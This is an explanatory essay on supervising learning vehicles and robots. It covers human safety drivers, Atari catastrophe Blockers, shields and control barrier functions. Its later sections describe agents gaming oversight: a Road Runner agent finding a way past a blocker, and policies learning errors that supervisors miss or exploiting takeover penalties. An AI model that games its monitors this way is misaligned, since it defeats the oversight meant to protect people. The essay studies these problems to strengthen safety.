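Several teams have let a policy learn on a vehicle, on a robot or in a simulator while a person stood ready to take over. The simulator studies counted the collisions that the person failed to prevent. The studies of real machines mostly reported how often the person took over and how well the policy performed afterwards, which is much weaker evidence of how often the person acted too late.

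### A small car on a private road

Kendall and colleagues ran their lane-following trial on a private road in a modified two-seat Renault Twizy. The policy received one camera image at a time, plus the speed and steering angle, and earned reward for the distance it covered before the safety driver intervened. One version learned directly from the pixels, and after 35 training episodes over 37 minutes it still needed one intervention in its test. The other first compressed each image with a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to summarise images and rebuild them from the summary. It learned to drive the whole road in 15 minutes.

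Those 15 minutes included very little driving. The car covered 195.5 metres in training, which would take 70 seconds at the 10 km/h limit. It may have gone more slowly, but the computer's optimisation and the driver's repositioning of the car must have taken up much of the session.

The speed limit did a lot to keep the trial safe. At 10 km/h, a car takes 2.6 seconds to travel 7.35 metres, the average distance between takeovers under random actions. At 50 km/h, it would take 0.53 seconds, which is less than the shortest average response time for any manufacturer in the California data (0.83 seconds), so a driver would have struggled to keep up. The automatic cut-off at 10 km/h also meant the driver did not have to judge when the car was going too fast.

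The road mattered at least as much. The driver took control when the car had left its lane and entered what Kendall and colleagues call an "unrecoverable" position. They evidently mean that the policy could not get back by itself, since the driver then returned the car to the lane. Waiting that long to intervene is reasonable on an empty road but may be too late with oncoming traffic.

Other people sometimes wanted to use the road. The driver could then end the episode and select "undo", which restored the policy to its state before the episode. This kept the encounter from distorting the training, but it also meant that the policy never learned from traffic, and the published results don't cover supervising it in traffic.

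The paper gives no count of collisions, near misses or late corrections. Even a complete count would be hard to turn into an estimate of p_t, because a correction half a second late would usually have left the car about a metre further off its line, where there was nothing to hit.

### Counting collisions in a simulator

In *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, Li, Peng and Zhou (2022) had a person supervise a learning car in MetaDrive, a simulator that generates roads with moving vehicles, traffic cones and warning triangles. The supervisor kept both hands on a steering wheel, pressed a paddle to take over, and drove until the danger had passed. Their method, HACO, learns without a reward from the simulator. Whenever the person takes over, it learns to value the person's action above the one the policy proposed, and it separately learns to avoid actions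 that trigger takeovers.

Training with HACO lasted 30,000 steps, or about 50 minutes, and the person drove for 28% of the steps. The car had about 30 safety violations, each a collision with a vehicle or obstacle. Without a supervisor, SAC, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, had about 2,760, and PPO, another standard algorithm, had about 24,000. Li, Peng and Zhou describe HACO's total as two orders of magnitude better than those of the ordinary learners.

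*From Learning to Mastery* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar experiment in the same simulator with a method called H-DSAC. It also learns from takeovers, but estimates a range of possible outcomes for each action instead of a single average. H-DSAC had 32 collisions in training, compared with 7,940 for SAC.

The unsupervised learners drove for much longer in both studies, which makes the raw totals misleading.

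| Study | Driver | Steps | Collisions | Collisions per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HACO | Policy with supervisor | 30,000 | 30 | 1.0 |
| HACO | SAC alone | 1,000,000 | 2,760 | 2.8 |
| HACO | PPO alone | 1,000,000 | 24,340 | 24 |
| H-DSAC | Policy with supervisor | 50,000 | 32 | 0.64 |
| H-DSAC | SAC alone | 1,000,000 | 7,940 | 7.9 |
| H-DSAC | Person alone | 50,000 | 23 | 0.46 |

Going by the totals, H-DSAC was about 250 times safer than SAC, but per step it was about 12 times safer. HACO was about 90 times safer than SAC by the totals, but less than 3 times safer per step.

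Comparing the rates is not quite fair either, because SAC's million steps include a long stretch after it had learned to avoid many collisions, which lowers its average. Its rate over the first 50,000 steps was presumably well above 7.9 per 1,000, so it probably collided more than twelve times as often as H-DSAC over the same stretch of training. But a person drove for about 14,800 of H-DSAC's 50,000 steps. If all 32 collisions happened while the policy was driving, the policy's own rate was 0.91 per 1,000 steps.

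Most of H-DSAC's advantage over SAC seems to come simply from having a person supervise. Li, Wang and colleagues also tested three other methods that learn from a supervisor, and these had 34, 49 and 56 collisions in 50,000 steps. The collision counts of all four methods are much closer to each other than to SAC's.

The person who drove alone still had 23 collisions. HACO ran 30,000 steps in 50 minutes, or ten a second. If H-DSAC's simulator ran at the same speed, the person hit something about every three and a half minutes. Either MetaDrive is much harder than ordinary traffic or people drive less carefully when a crash has no consequences. The supervisors in both studies also allowed far more collisions than anyone would accept on a road, and HACO's car had one about every 100 seconds.

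H-DSAC's rate was 8% of SAC's, but that ratio does not measure the share of unsafe actions the supervisor let through, because the two learners did not attempt the same unsafe actions. H-DSAC learned from the person's driving as well as from being stopped, so its policy probably attempted fewer unsafe actions as training went on. Measuring p_t × p_c would require counterfactual simulations like Waymo's.

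The HACO study also compared two styles of supervision. The resulting policy reached its destination in 83% of test episodes when the person intervened often and briefly, but in 40% when the person intervened less often and drove for longer each time. Li, Peng and Zhou ran this comparison only once, but it suggests that frequent interventions need not hold back a policy that can learn from them. The interventions also shape how the policy drives. The supervisors tended to rescue the car by slowing it down, and the trained policies drove slowly and often gave way at junctions.

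### Campus roads with pedestrians

Li, Wang and colleagues then used H-DSAC to train a real vehicle on the campus roads of Tianjin University, among pedestrians, cyclists and other cars. The driver could take over by pressing a button, turning the wheel or using the pedals. The policy chose ten actions a second for 100,000 steps, which comes to 2 hours and 47 minutes, although the paper reports about two hours.

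For the first 10,000 steps, the car behaved almost at random and the driver took over frequently. It improved until about step 40,000, when it drove straight but its speed varied noticeably. Around step 50,000 it began to meet pedestrians, cyclists and traffic in more complex situations, and the takeover rate rose sharply. The rate fell again by step 60,000, and by step 80,000 the car could complete the route by itself.

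The rise came about 83 minutes into the session, after the policy had been improving for over an hour. A supervisor whose attention had declined along with the error rate would have been poorly prepared for it. This driver took over more often, so was evidently still watching. But the paper doesn't report how late the takeovers came or how close the car got to anyone, so we can't tell whether the driver caught the errors with time to spare or barely in time.

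The last 20,000 steps of the run took 33 minutes, which is also too short to show that the policy no longer needed its supervisor. Even if the driver never had to intervene in that time, we could be 95% confident only that the policy needed help less than once every 11 minutes on average.

A falling takeover rate can mean that the policy is improving or that the supervisor is missing more errors, because the rate counts only the errors the supervisor acted on. Li, Wang and colleagues partly addressed this ambiguity by testing the finished policy on a second route, where it went around a stationary vehicle and handled a busy junction. Such a test shows that the policy improved, but not what the supervisor missed during training.

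### Small robots and model cars

More recent experiments have used machines that can do less damage. In *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025) trained a four-legged robot and a wheeled delivery robot while a person supervised with a joystick. In one task, the robot had to travel along a corridor 20 metres long and 2.5 metres wide, past obstacles and people who sometimes walked straight into its path. It made 2,000 decisions at five a second, so the person supervised for about seven minutes, and the whole session took less than 15 minutes.

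The finished policy passed a walking person in 18 of 20 tests and a fixed obstacle in 17 of 20. It stopped in all 20 tests in which a person suddenly appeared. A test counted as a failure if the robot hit something or got stuck. A robot that fails one time in ten when it meets a pedestrian still needs a supervisor, but its failures are now rare enough that the supervisor may begin to relax. Peng and colleagues don't say how many collisions occurred during training.

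In simulation, they replaced the human supervisor with a trained program that took over whenever it assigned a low enough probability to the learner's action. Researchers often need such a stand-in to repeat an experiment many times. Because the program never gets tired or reacts late, these experiments can show how well a learning method uses interventions, but not whether a person could provide them.

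Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?*, trained a robot arm with a 16-jointed hand to pick up objects and open drawers. The operator followed a fixed rule of taking over, using a foot pedal, only when the robot was about to drop the object or leave its workspace. A model learned from these interventions to predict when the operator was about to take over, and the policy received a penalty for heading towards such situations.

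In the drawer task, the operator controlled 1.8% of recent steps by the end of training, compared with 11.3% for a similar method without the prediction. The new policy also succeeded in 19 of 20 tests without an operator to correct it, compared with 15 of 20 for the other method's policy. Because success rose as takeovers fell, we have some reason to think the policy really improved. But the study used only one operator and one training run per task, and neither measure counts drops that the operator was too slow to prevent.

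Model racing cars are a closer comparison to road vehicles. In *Continual-RL for Generalization in Autonomous Racing on the RoboRacer Platform*, Siegert, Ghignone and Magno (2026) trained one that could choose speeds of up to 10 metres per second. The car drove itself only while a person held down a button. It would therefore stop driving itself if the supervisor dropped the controller, but not if the supervisor looked away while still pressing the button.

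An earlier project used an automatic filter that compared the car's heading with the planned racing line and switched to a conventional controller when necessary. The filter failed to detect an imminent crash if the car was sliding out of a corner but still pointing parallel to the line. This was one reason Siegert and colleagues chose a human supervisor, who can see the car slide even if nobody has written a rule about sliding. They report that the car learned to drive slowly after only a few episodes, and that after a few minutes the operator had to intervene only occasionally.

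Other teams have trained similar cars without a supervisor. In *Drive Fast, Learn Faster* (2025), a conventional controller took over after a failure and steered the car back to its line. The car in *ReBound* (2026) collided with things and recovered by itself, and people only had to place it on the course and change its batteries. A tenth-scale car's crashes do little harm, so it can learn from them, and a supervisor who allows a few has not failed in any important way. A successful training run is therefore weak evidence that the supervisor could protect pedestrians.

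Liu et al. (2026) argue in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* that the need for constant human vigilance limits how long and how widely people can train robots, because supervisors tire, respond late and cost money. Most of the runs above avoided the problem of fatigue by finishing within about an hour.

### From a person to an automatic blocker

Saunders and colleagues tried to remove this limit by training software to do the supervisor's job. One of two researchers watched every frame of a slowed-down Atari game for about four and a half hours and blocked any catastrophic action. The team trained a neural network called the Blocker on these decisions, and it then took over the supervision while the game ran at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

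Each game had one kind of catastrophe: moving the paddle near the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting the agent's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and dying on the first level in Road Runner. Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game.

With oversight, there were no catastrophes in Pong or Space Invaders, and the agents still learned to play well. The Pong Blocker also worked on agents it hadn't seen in training, including one that had previously earned rewards for entering the forbidden zone. In Road Runner, agents still died under oversight, but the rate fell from one death every 200 frames to one every 10,000.

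The perfect score in Pong is limited evidence of how reliably people block catastrophic actions. The person labelled about 120 such actions, so even if none got through, we can be 95% confident only that the person's miss rate was below 2.5%. The game also paused until the person decided. Saunders and colleagues used only catastrophes that could be avoided by a correction just beforehand, so the person did not need to be good at the game. They expect their method to be less useful for driving accidents that a late correction can't prevent.

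In Road Runner, dying at exactly the right moment makes an agent repeat part of the first level, where it can earn more points than on the harder second level. The first Blocker for the game prevented the usual version of this trick, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It ran along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the Coyote to kill it. The Blocker did not block this, presumably because the screen looked too different from its training examples. The death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight.

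The researchers then reviewed the 20,000 frames of training data and found mistakes in the labels. They spent 20 minutes correcting them and retrained the Blocker, which reduced the average death rate by a factor of 20. People had therefore made serious errors even though the game was slowed down enough for them to study each frame. They could find and correct those errors afterwards, but a safety driver cannot do this in time to prevent a crash.

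### Why the oversight could not stop

Saunders and colleagues tested whether a supervisor could leave once the policy had learned what to avoid. They gave some agents a large penalty for each catastrophe but no longer blocked catastrophes. The agents learned to avoid most of them, but in all three games the catastrophe rate seemed to settle above zero.

In Pong, the cause was catastrophic forgetting. An agent that avoids the forbidden zone stops collecting examples of what happens there, and further training on other situations can overwrite what it learned. It then enters the zone again, receives the penalty and relearns to avoid it. Even after the agent had mastered the game, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action kept moving between one in a billion and three in ten.

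The researchers confirmed this by switching off learning in a trained agent and, separately, by making it always choose its highest-rated action to remove chance from its choices.

| How the agent chose actions | Learning on | Learning off |
|---|---|---|
| With some randomness | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Always its highest-rated action | 0.079 | 0 |

The figures are attempted catastrophes per episode. The rate fell only when the agent stopped learning. Removing randomness from its choices did not lower the rate while it was still learning, but an agent that had stopped both learning and choosing at random attempted no catastrophes.

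Something similar happened with a real racing car. Siegert and colleagues moved it to a new track and started with an empty replay buffer, the store of past experiences from which many learning programs continue to train. After a few moments of training, the car's performance collapsed and it drove as it had at the beginning. They avoided this by keeping 5,000 varied samples from earlier tracks, and accepted that the car might still lose some of what it had learned.

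A policy's good record does not justify less attention from its safety driver while the policy is still learning. Developers can greatly reduce the danger by freezing the policy, but then it no longer explores.

### How long a person would have to watch

Saunders and colleagues give a simple formula for the human time needed to train a Blocker:

C = t × ρ × N

The total time, C, is the product of the time a person takes to label one observation (t), the number of observations for each catastrophic one (ρ), and the number of catastrophic examples the Blocker needs (N). In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120, so C was 15,936 seconds, or about 4.4 hours.

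The person needed so little time only because the agent kept attempting catastrophes. Once it had learned to avoid them, ρ rose to about 100,000. If the agent had behaved that well from the start, the person would have needed 0.8 × 100,000 × 120 seconds, or about 110 days of continuous watching, to collect the same 120 examples. A person therefore has to watch a safer policy for longer to collect enough examples to train an automatic replacement.

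We can apply the formula to a car that makes ten decisions a second. The supervisor watches in real time, so t is 0.1 seconds. If the policy attempts an unsafe action once an hour, ρ is 36,000, and collecting 120 examples takes 120 hours. If it attempts one every ten hours, collecting them takes 1,200 hours. The Blocker would probably need many more than 120 examples, because a car can go wrong in far more ways than a paddle can move too low.

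One remedy Saunders and colleagues suggest is an agent that explores aggressively at first, so that it attempts many catastrophes early. This makes sense when a person can reliably block every attempt, as in a slowed-down game. On a road, it would give the safety driver the heaviest workload when the policy is least predictable.

### Does training favour errors the supervisor misses?

If a policy earns reward until the driver supervising it intervenes, training teaches it to avoid interventions, which is not quite the same as driving safely. The policy loses the rest of the episode's reward when the driver stops an error, but it loses nothing for an unnoticed error unless that error ends in a crash. Training should therefore reduce noticeable errors more than unnoticed ones. If an unnoticed error also increases the distance driven, training will make it more common.

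Suppose a policy makes 100 unsafe actions an hour, of which 90 are obvious and 10 are subtle. The supervisor stops 99% of the obvious ones and half of the subtle ones, so on average 5.9 an hour end in harm. If training then removes 99% of the obvious errors and none of the subtle ones, unsafe actions fall by 89%, but harm falls by only 15%, to about 5 an hour. The supervisor is as alert as before but now stops just 54% of unsafe actions, down from 94%. In practice, training would also reduce the subtle errors, because the supervisor stops some of them, but more slowly.

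Crashes give the policy some feedback even when the supervisor noticed nothing wrong beforehand. This feedback is least useful for errors that rarely cause a crash. Suppose a car passes cyclists too closely and hits one in every thousand. If the supervisor considers the gap acceptable, the other 999 passes give the policy no signal that it should leave more room.

Road Runner provides the clearest example, since the agent found and repeated a way of dying that the Blocker failed to detect. But the Blocker was a classifier whose training had finished, so it could not learn from its mistakes, whereas a person who saw the Road Runner die in that corner would probably block the move next time. In Pong, even the agent that had learned to seek out the forbidden zone never got past the Blocker, which shows that an agent cannot always find a weakness.

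Finding a supervisor's blind spots also takes many attempts. If each frame counts as one decision, a car making ten decisions a second would need about 444 hours to match 16 million frames. The Twizy drove for a few minutes and the campus vehicle for under three hours, so neither had much chance of finding its supervisor's blind spots. A hundred cars sharing one policy could make the same number of decisions in under five hours, but they would probably have many supervisors, whose blind spots would not all be the same.

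Discounting in Kendall and colleagues' trial also limited what the policy could learn about its driver. Their algorithm multiplied future reward by 0.9 for each step of delay. At ten steps a second, an intervention three seconds away counted for only about 4% as much as an immediate one. The policy could still learn to make small errors that the driver tolerates, but training would do little to reinforce a longer strategy, such as driving well for a minute so that the driver relaxes.

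The HACO study shows that policies can adapt to human takeovers in unwanted ways. When Li, Peng and Zhou gave the policy a fixed penalty for every takeover, it learned not to move at all. They suspect this was partly because people intervene slightly late, so the penalty can fall on a correct action that the policy has just taken to avoid danger. When they removed the penalty, the policy drove straight towards the edge of the road, because takeovers now raised its estimate of success. Neither policy reached the destination in any test. HACO avoids these outcomes with a milder penalty, which grows with the difference between the policy's action and the person's.

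Any supervisor would notice these failures, and Li, Peng and Zhou ran each version only once. The failures show that a policy can learn to exploit or avoid a supervisor's reactions instead of learning the task. None of these driving experiments set out to test whether a policy would learn to make dangerous errors that a human driver overlooks, and the failures are not evidence that one did.

Yin and colleagues' model predicts what the operator will do, not what will cause damage. They kept its prediction out of the part of the system that estimates long-term reward so that the operator's habits wouldn't change what counted as success. But the prediction still influences which actions the policy chooses, so if the operator consistently overlooks a certain kind of slip, the model will learn to treat it as safe.

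Developers can weaken the effect by penalising harm directly as well as takeovers. Siegert and colleagues did this with their racing car, which lost 16 points for a collision and 10 when the operator released the button. The car therefore lost points for a crash even if the operator had not seen it coming. On a public road, a developer can't let the policy learn from collisions, but could penalise near misses that the car's sensors record, such as passing within a metre of a cyclist. These penalties would cover only the errors that someone had thought to measure, so the supervisor would still have to notice the rest.

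## How do shields and control barrier functions do the same job?

An automatic filter can check an exploring policy's next action before the car carries it out, because the action passes through the car's computer first. By then the action already includes the random noise, so the filter only has to predict what the action would lead to, not what the policy will choose. An engineer must supply a model of how the car and its surroundings behave, and an exact statement of the harm to prevent. Shields and control barrier functions are two ways of building a filter from these.

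### Building a shield

A shield divides the world into a finite number of states and time into steps. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) took shielding from formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves systems obey written rules, and applied it to policies that are still learning.

Suppose a car follows a lorry along a road divided into cells. The car's speed is 0, 1, 2 or 3 cells per step. At each step the car speeds up by one, holds its speed or slows down by one, and then moves. The lorry either rolls forward one cell or stays where it is. An engineer can build a shield for the car as follows:

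1. Model the situation as a game. A state consists of the car's speed and its gap to the lorry. The environment moves the lorry, and the agent chooses what the car does.
2. Mark the unsafe states, which are those with no gap left.
3. Work backwards. Mark every state in which each available action could lead to a marked state, and repeat until a pass finds nothing new. The first pass marks speed 2 with a gap of 1, and speed 3 with a gap of 1 or 2, because even a braking car would reach the lorry. The second pass marks speed 3 with a gap of 3, because braking leads to speed 2 with a gap of 1. The third finds nothing.
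4. In each unmarked state, allow the actions that cannot lead to a marked state, and choose one of them to replace the rest.

Suppose a car is moving at speed 2, with a gap of 6 between it and a lorry. If the car speeds up and the lorry doesn't move, the car reaches speed 3 with a gap of 3. It hasn't hit anything, but it is no longer guaranteed to stop in time. The shield therefore blocks "speed up" and allows the other two actions.

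If the lorry does roll forward, the gap is 4 and speeding up would have been harmless. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shields interfere as little as possible, but only relative to the model. A shield blocks an action if it could lead to a violation in any world that fits the model, however unlikely that world is. An engineer who knew that the lorry never stops could build a shield that blocked less.

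The rules can also cover timing. Alshiekh and colleagues describe a 100-litre water tank that must neither overflow nor run dry. Up to 1 litre a second flows out, and 1 to 2 litres a second flow in while a valve is open. To limit wear, the valve must stay in each new position for at least three seconds. Their shield keeps the valve from opening when the level is above 93 litres. Three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres, which would fill a tank already holding 94. A simpler device that closed the valve at 99 litres could act too late, because a valve opened only a second earlier would have to stay open for two more.

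A shield can give the policy a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can let the policy choose freely and replace any unsafe choice. In the second case, the learning algorithm can either penalise the rejected action or credit it with the reward the replacement earned. If it credits the rejected action, the policy has no reason to stop proposing it. Even a penalty doesn't guarantee that the finished policy will avoid unsafe actions, so Alshiekh and colleagues conclude that the shield must stay on after training.

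Saunders and colleagues' Atari agents also kept attempting catastrophic actions after the blocking stopped. But a developer can leave a shield running at little cost, and would have to pay a safety driver for every hour.

### Control barrier functions

A grid of cells represents speed and distance only roughly. A control barrier function works with the continuous values instead. It is a function h of the state that is zero or more in every state the designer counts as safe and negative everywhere else. The filter keeps h from falling below zero by allowing only actions that satisfy

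dh/dt ≥ −αh

Here dh/dt is the rate at which h changes, and α is a positive constant that the designer chooses. h can fall quickly while it is large, only slowly as it approaches zero, and not at all when it is zero.

*Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) traces the idea to a theorem by Nagumo from the 1940s. Nagumo's condition applies only at the boundary of the safe set, where h must not be falling. The newer condition also applies inside the set, so a filter can begin to correct the car before it reaches the boundary. If every state offers at least one allowed action, any sufficiently smooth controller that takes only allowed actions keeps the system in the safe set.

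When the policy proposes an action that breaks the condition, the filter replaces it with the nearest allowed action, measured by squared difference. If the proposed speed for a car is slightly too high, the filter lowers it slightly. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* compares this with filters that do nothing until the car reaches the boundary and then switch to a fallback. Switching leaves the policy more freedom in principle, but if the policy keeps heading for the boundary, the controls can chatter between its actions and the fallback.

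### A car approaching an obstacle

Suppose a car drives straight towards a stationary obstacle. Its distance from the obstacle is D, its speed is v and its maximum braking is b. A suitable barrier function is

h = D − v²/(2b)

The second term is the car's stopping distance, so h is the gap that would remain if the car braked fully from now on. This follows a method in Ames and colleagues' paper, in which h is the smallest safety margin that a chosen evasive manoeuvre, such as hard braking or a swerve, would leave.

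The distance D alone would not work as h. It shrinks at the rate v, which pressing a pedal cannot change instantly, so the condition would not depend on the action taken now.

If the car accelerates at a (negative when it brakes), D changes at −v and v changes at a, so dh/dt = −v − va/b. Putting this into the condition and rearranging gives a limit on acceleration:

a ≤ b(αh/v − 1)

At 50 km/h with b = 6 metres per second squared, the stopping distance is 16 metres. The table shows the filter's limits with α = 1 per second. The last column shows what happens to a car without a filter if its supervisor starts to react at each distance and brakes fully one second later.

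| Distance to obstacle | h | Filter's limit | Result with a supervisor who takes 1 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 m | 23.9 m | Accelerate at up to 4.3 m/s² | Stops with 10 m to spare |
| 30 m | 13.9 m | No further acceleration | Stops just short |
| 25 m | 8.9 m | Brake at 2.1 m/s² or more | Hits at 28 km/h |
| 20 m | 3.9 m | Brake at 4.3 m/s² or more | Hits at 39 km/h |
| 16 m | 0 m | Brake at 6 m/s² | Hits at 46 km/h |

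If the policy keeps commanding acceleration from 30 metres away, the filter smoothly increases the braking to a peak of about 4.7 metres per second squared. After 3.5 seconds the car is half a metre from the obstacle and moving at less than 1 metre per second. It then creeps forward more and more slowly without touching it.

The filter prevents any further acceleration from a distance of v²/(2b) + v/α. A supervisor with response time T has to begin reacting at v²/(2b) + vT. With α = 1 per second and T = 1 second, both distances are 30 metres. At that distance, the filter only keeps the car from speeding up and could still stop it by braking from 16 metres, while the supervisor has to commit to a full stop.

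That decision is difficult because at 30 metres the policy may not have done anything wrong. A policy that brakes at a comfortable 3 metres per second squared would start 32 metres from the obstacle, so the supervisor has about 0.16 seconds to conclude that it won't brake. Waiting longer risks a crash, but intervening without waiting will interrupt many approaches that the policy would have handled well. The filter avoids this dilemma because it can wait for the policy's actual command.

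Someone still has to choose h, however. Ames and colleagues also give a barrier function for adaptive cruise control, h = D − τv, which keeps a time gap of τ seconds to the vehicle ahead. With τ = 1 second, a 14-metre gap is acceptable at 50 km/h, although the car needs 16 metres to stop. That gap may be enough behind a vehicle that also needs room to stop, but it would not be on Victor and colleagues' test track, where the vehicle ahead changed lanes and revealed a stationary object.

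### Filters that simulate an escape

In the braking case, a simple formula gives the margin that an evasive manoeuvre would leave. For a more complicated manoeuvre, a filter can find the margin by simulating the manoeuvre while the car drives. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compares three filters that do this. Each starts from a backup policy, such as moving to an empty lane, and a set of states in which the backup can keep the car safe indefinitely.

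Model predictive shielding simulates one step of the learned policy followed by the backup. If the simulated car stays safe and reaches the final set, the learned policy keeps control for that step. If not, the backup takes over immediately.

Gatekeeper runs the same test for many switching times and looks for the longest time the learned policy could safely run before the backup takes over. Switching after three seconds may be safe even if switching after a twentieth of a second is not. Backup control barrier functions use the simulated escape to calculate the safety margin. Then, among the actions that preserve that margin, they choose the one closest to the policy's.

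A highway simulation shows how much this choice matters. A car was driving at 10 metres per second in a clear lane, with a moving vehicle in the next lane and an empty lane beyond it. The backup manoeuvre was to change to the empty lane. Staying in lane was safe, but two of the filters repeatedly overrode the driving controller and changed lanes, because they judged safety by whether the backup manoeuvre would still work.

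| Filter | Time the driving controller kept control | Average computation time |
|---|---|---|
| Backup control barrier function | 60.8% | 27.9 ms |
| Model predictive shielding | 67.5% | 2.6 ms |
| Gatekeeper | 100% | 3.6 ms |

These are averages over only five trials. In a second simulation, a robot had to travel along a corridor that a faster obstacle repeatedly swept through, and its backup was to hide in a side pocket. All three filters kept the robot safe, but only gatekeeper let it reach its goal. The other two sent it back to the pocket whenever the obstacle approached.

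The slowest filter took 28 milliseconds on the highway, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 39 centimetres. California's test drivers took 1.14 seconds on average, and a car at that speed travels about 16 metres in that time. The comparison somewhat favours the filters, because their times exclude how long sensors take to detect an obstacle and brakes take to act.

Gatekeeper's advantage might shrink with a policy that explores. In the highway test, Gatekeeper searched up to six seconds ahead, and a policy that acts ten times a second would make 60 random changes to its actions in that time. A developer could draw the random numbers in advance and include them in the simulation. But a policy that drives from camera images would also need simulated images of the road ahead, and errors in those images would make its later actions harder to forecast. Model predictive shielding needs only the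 next action, which the policy has already chosen.

### What filtering does to learning

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a perfect filter need not prevent a policy from finding the best safe actions in the long run. A perfect filter here is the ideal one that Hsu and colleagues describe, which overrides only actions that could lead out of the recoverable states.

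In this argument, the filter is part of the environment in which the policy learns. It leaves safe actions unchanged and replaces unsafe actions with safe ones. A policy with the filter can therefore do exactly what safe policies can do without it, so the highest achievable score is the same for both. A learning algorithm that would find the best policy in an ordinary task can still do so with the filter in place, provided that the filter stays on after learning ends.

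Besides a perfect filter, the theorem requires that every training episode start in a recoverable state, that rewards be bounded, and that the rules of the world and the rewards not change over time. Real roads don't fully meet these conditions, since a wet surface changes how a car responds to its controls. The theorem also doesn't cover how quickly the policy learns.

Oh and colleagues then counted safety violations during training, using a small simulated car. In one task the car drove to a goal while avoiding four pillars and a surrounding wall. In the other it circled as fast as it could inside a wall. They compared two filters with two unfiltered learners. One learner was SAC, the standard algorithm also used as a baseline in the driving studies, with each episode ending at a violation. The other was CPO, which tries to keep the expected number of violations within a budget.

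| Training method | Violations in training |
|---|---|
| Filter that simulates the action and then a stop | None in either task |
| Filter that relies on a neural network's estimate of safety | Some, but fewer than either unfiltered learner |
| SAC without a filter | Most in the circling task |
| CPO without a filter | Most in the goal task |

Oh and colleagues ran each method five times, for 100,000 steps in the goal task and 150,000 in the circling task. The simulating filter had no violations in its 1.25 million steps. The filtered policies scored at least as well as the unfiltered ones. In the circling task, the car learned faster and reached a higher final score with the simulating filter, probably because it wasted less of its training on runs that ended at the wall.

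The human supervisors of HACO and H-DSAC allowed roughly one collision per 1,000 steps, but it would be unfair to compare them directly with Oh and colleagues' filter, because they dealt with moving traffic. Oh and colleagues' car faced only fixed obstacles and was always safe once it had stopped. It also drove only in a simulator, where the filter could forecast the result of an action far more accurately than it could on a road. The experiment shows that a valid filter can prevent every violation without harming the final policy, but not that anyone can build such a filter for a city street.

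### When the model is wrong

A formal guarantee applies to the model, so it can fail on the real system if the model's numbers are wrong. If the road in the braking example is wet and the car can brake at only 4 metres per second squared instead of 6, it needs 24 metres to stop from 50 km/h. If the policy tries to accelerate from 30 metres away, the filter brakes gently at first, because its model allows for harder braking later, and the car hits the obstacle at about 10 km/h. A filter that did nothing until 16 metres and then braked fully would hit it at 29 km/h.

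The engineer could assume wet-road braking (b = 4) all the time. The filter would then stop the car safely, but it would also rule out all further acceleration from 38 metres instead of 30, even on dry days. Every pessimistic assumption rules out some useful actions. For example, a delivery car that treated every parked van as about to pull out would be very safe, but it might never get down a busy street.

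The guarantee also requires the car to start in the safe set. If a pedestrian steps out 12 metres ahead of a car doing 50 km/h, h drops to about −4 metres. Ames and colleagues show that a filter can bring a system back to the safe set after noise or a modelling error pushes it out, as long as the system can take the necessary actions. Here the condition requires braking at nearly 8 metres per second squared, but the car can manage only 6.

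Shields have the same weakness. Alshiekh and colleagues' algorithm counts any state in which the world departs from the model as a win for the agent. This makes sense mathematically, because no shield can defend against everything. But if the water tank in their example starts leaking 3 litres a second, the proof no longer applies.

Filters also depend on sensors and software to locate objects. In Tempe, Uber's software detected Elaine Herzberg but did not recognize that she was crossing the road. A filter that used the software's predictions would have made the same mistake. A more cautious filter might have avoided it by assuming, as Cano Córdoba and colleagues did in their pedestrian model, that a person can walk in any direction. It would still have needed her position, and a filter cannot respond to a pedestrian whom the sensors miss.

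### Harms that nobody wrote down

A filter prevents only the harms in its specification. The barrier function in the braking example keeps the car from hitting what is in front of it. It does not account for the vehicle behind, so the filter may brake at 4.3 metres per second squared for an obstacle 20 metres ahead even when a lorry is following a few metres back.

*Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) discusses another omission. Designers usually specify unsafe states for a classical shield, so to set rules about speed and acceleration they have to add both to the model by hand. Without such rules, a shield could prevent a collision by braking hard enough to injure a passenger.

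Cano and colleagues' shields handle these rules automatically by remembering earlier positions. A speed limit requires remembering one earlier position, a limit on acceleration two, and a limit on jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) three. Cano and colleagues prove that these numbers are the minimum. With 1,000 possible positions, a shield that limits acceleration may have to consider a million histories, and one that limits jerk a billion. Their faster algorithm solves the speed rule first and discards every history that breaks it before moving on to acceleration.

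Even a very detailed specification leaves things out. A driver who has never seen a fire hose lying across a road can recognise that the car shouldn't drive over it. The same driver can understand a police officer's wave, or guess that a child may follow a ball into the street. The racing-car filter that Siegert and colleagues decided against left out any rule about sliding.

We don't know how often people catch such harms in time. Experiments such as those by Greenlee and colleagues and by Victor and colleagues tested drivers on hazards chosen beforehand, and found that drivers often miss even hazards they have heard about. An unfamiliar hazard may stand out more because it is strange, or it may take longer to understand. A supervisor looking at a phone can also miss a fire hose they would otherwise recognise.

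Omissions from a filter's rules matter more when the policy is learning, because training can favour errors that nothing stops. A filter with no rule about how closely a car may pass cyclists will miss every close pass, on every car in the fleet. A human supervisor who misses one close pass may object to the next.

### When there are too many variables

Exact filters quickly become too large to compute. Cano Córdoba and colleagues described each car at their junction with 51 positions and 21 speeds, or 1,071 combinations. Two cars make about 1.1 million states, and a third would raise this to 1.2 billion. Their shield for a single pedestrian took 0.8 seconds to compute, and 119 seconds when it also had to handle sensor data arriving three steps late.

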